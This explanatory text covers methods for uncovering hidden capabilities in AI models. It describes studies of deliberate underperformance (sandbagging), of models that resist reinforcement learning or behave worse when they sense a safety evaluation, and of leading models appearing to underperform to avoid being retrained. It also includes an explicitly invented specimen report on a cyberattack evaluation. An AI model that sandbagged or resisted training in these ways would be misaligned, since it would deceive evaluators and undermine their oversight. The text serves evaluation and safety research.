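On tasks with long answers, such as programming, further training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password. But demonstrations that were often wrong, or that the model couldn't imitate well, recovered less of the skill, no matter how many were used. This could become a serious limitation once models have skills that no human can demonstrate.

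*The Elicitation Game* (2025) then compared prompts with worked examples, training against refusals and training on demonstrations as methods of recovery. Methods that trained the model generally worked best, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

Evaluators in these studies knew that the model had hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who did not know which models were hiding them. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify which models were underperforming. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and labelled all three normal models as sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it classified two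 correctly.

Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do. Demonstrations of other tasks did not recover the hidden skill. Neither did training against refusals, so a helpful-only model may still be sandbagging.

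The *Exploration Hacking* study tested whether a model could resist *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model's better attempts. If the model never makes a good attempt at a task, this training has nothing to reward. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to hold back on biology questions or on programming tasks related to AI research, then tried to recover the skill.

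Reinforcement learning restored performance when the model's tendency to underperform was weak. On one programming benchmark, a model that had only been instructed to do badly recovered fully within 100 training steps, but a model trained to do badly stayed well below its true level for more than 500 steps. Another model passed about 65% of programming tests normally and about 20% when there was a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning did not close this gap if the initial training had been strong enough. In a biology test with a search tool, the model became less accurate in what it treated as an evaluation while improving elsewhere.

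Recovery was harder when the model failed the same way every time, because its attempts differed too little for training to favour any of them. It was easier on tasks that gave partial credit. An evaluator who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore prefer tasks with many separate checks to those with a single pass-or-fail check.

Training on good examples recovered the skill even where reinforcement learning had failed. It took 10 steps on the biology questions and about 100 on the programming tasks, with examples from a smaller model. Jang and colleagues treat this as a basic check rather than a solution, because an evaluator may not have such examples for a dangerous skill.

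Jang and colleagues' models openly reasoned about underperforming. Another model could reliably tell them from weaker honest models when it saw only the programming answers and short justifications. Taylor and colleagues' team had much less success with transcripts, but its opponents had trained their models to escape detection.

Jang and colleagues also conclude that today's leading models don't resist training spontaneously, but one of their own results makes this less certain. They gave 12 leading models biology questions and files about their supposed training. Even in the condition with the least information, a judge model classified 17.9% of responses as deliberate underperformance to avoid being changed by training. That rate is too high to ignore, even though the setting was artificial and the judge may have made mistakes.

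An evaluator who can train the model should train it on a few correct demonstrations of the test task and see whether the score rises. Someone who can use it only through the developer's interface may have to accept the developer's assurance that nobody has suppressed the skill.

### A specimen report

Published results often leave out what a reader needs to interpret them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes two scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart. One report had used the official agent loop and the other a custom one, and an afternoon's reading did not settle which score to cite. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 on a disclosure scale from 0 to 1, while four older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66.

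The report below is for an invented model, Alder-2. All its numbers are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an agent find and demonstrate a security hole in an unfamiliar business program without human help? |
| Attacker | A small group that has the model without refusals and can spend $50 per attempt |
| Tasks | 70 held-out tasks, five attempts each |
| Scaffold | ReAct loop with a command line, compaction and a notes file; it beat the developer's own scaffold on the development tasks |
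| Refusal condition | Helpful-only version, classifiers off |
| Environment | Simulated network, reset before each attempt, no internet access |
| Success by token budget | 24% at 2.5 million, 32% at 5 million, 40% at 10 million, 46% at 20 million, 50% at 40 million |
| 95% interval at the cap | 40% to 60% |
| Slope at the cap | 13 points per tenfold increase, based on 14 late successes |
| Causes of the 175 failures | 77 stuck, 42 out of tokens while progressing, 32 wrong conclusions, 17 cheating, 7 refusals |
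| Check for hidden skill | After training on four demonstrations, 30 successes in 52 development attempts, compared with 28 before |
| Cost | $4,200, or $24 per success |
| Released version, same scaffold and budget | 18% success; refusals or blocks ended 60% of attempts |

The strongest claim these data support is that an agent built on Alder-2 succeeds about half of the time on tasks like these, given 40 million tokens per attempt and no refusals. This is a lower bound, because success was still rising at the cap and 42 attempts ran out of tokens while making progress. How cheating is counted hardly matters, because the success rate would be 53% without the 17 cheating attempts and 55% if they counted as successes, both well inside the interval.

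Alder-2 may be able to do some of the 25 tasks it never solved, because five failures on a task are weak evidence that the model can't do it. The 18% for the released version applies only to people who use it as intended, because nobody in this test tried to get around the safeguards.

A useful standard to compare this with comes from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which proposes six things that every agent evaluation should report:

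- the exact model and its reasoning budget;
- the scaffold, including prompts, memory, tools, retries and helper agents;
- the test environment, including network access, credentials and any effect on real people or systems;
- separate counts of what the agent attempted, completed, completed within the rules and completed with outside verification;
- repeated trials, costs, time taken, human interventions and the severity of failures;
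- an archive of the agent's actions, as far as privacy and security allow.

The specimen describes the environment reasonably well. It could give the separate counts by adding that Alder-2 made 350 attempts, passed the scoring program in 192 and stayed within the rules in 175 of those. If someone then reproduced 40 of the 175 by hand and all 40 held up, up to about 7% of the successes could still be false, at 95% confidence. The specimen lacks the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the full prompts and the time each attempt took. It also gives no archive, and publishing one in full would be unwise if it contained working attacks.

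The NAAIMES guide adds more technical details, such as the provider that ran the model, the version of the test code and a record of every setting tried and rejected. It formally excludes agent tests, though it says many of its practices apply to them. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. With 25 scored tasks instead of 70, the margin of error on Alder-2's 50% would grow from 10 points to 17, a large loss of precision in exchange for more tuning. The guide builds on a CAISI draft that was open for public comment until 31 March 2026, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

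A report should state the strongest claim its data support and the conditions under which the result no longer holds. Otherwise, readers will supply their own claim and keep using it after circumstances have changed. The six items include neither the claim nor the conditions, and NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

### When to repeat the test

Alder-2 would need to be tested again after any further training, or if a new scaffold raised its success on the development tasks by more than 10 points. If token prices halved, the same attacker could afford 80 million tokens, which would add about 4 points if the slope stayed the same. That alone might not justify a new test, but two or three such price cuts would. If the answers to the held-out tasks became public, the evaluator would need new tasks before testing another model.

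Some changes require only part of the test. Adjusting the classifiers would affect only the result for the released version. If the developer published the weights, the evaluator would have to add attackers who can train the model themselves.

A new version of a model doesn't always need a full investigation. METR had already judged that small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from a model escaping human control. It relied partly on that judgement when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it saw no change critical to those risks in the model's architecture, training incentives or surroundings. It still measured the new model's time horizon, which was in line with the trend. If the horizon had been far above the trend, the earlier judgement would not have been enough.

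The report should also set a final date, in case the evaluator doesn't notice any of these changes. For Alder-2, a sensible limit would be six months, the period METR's forecast for OpenAI's models covered.
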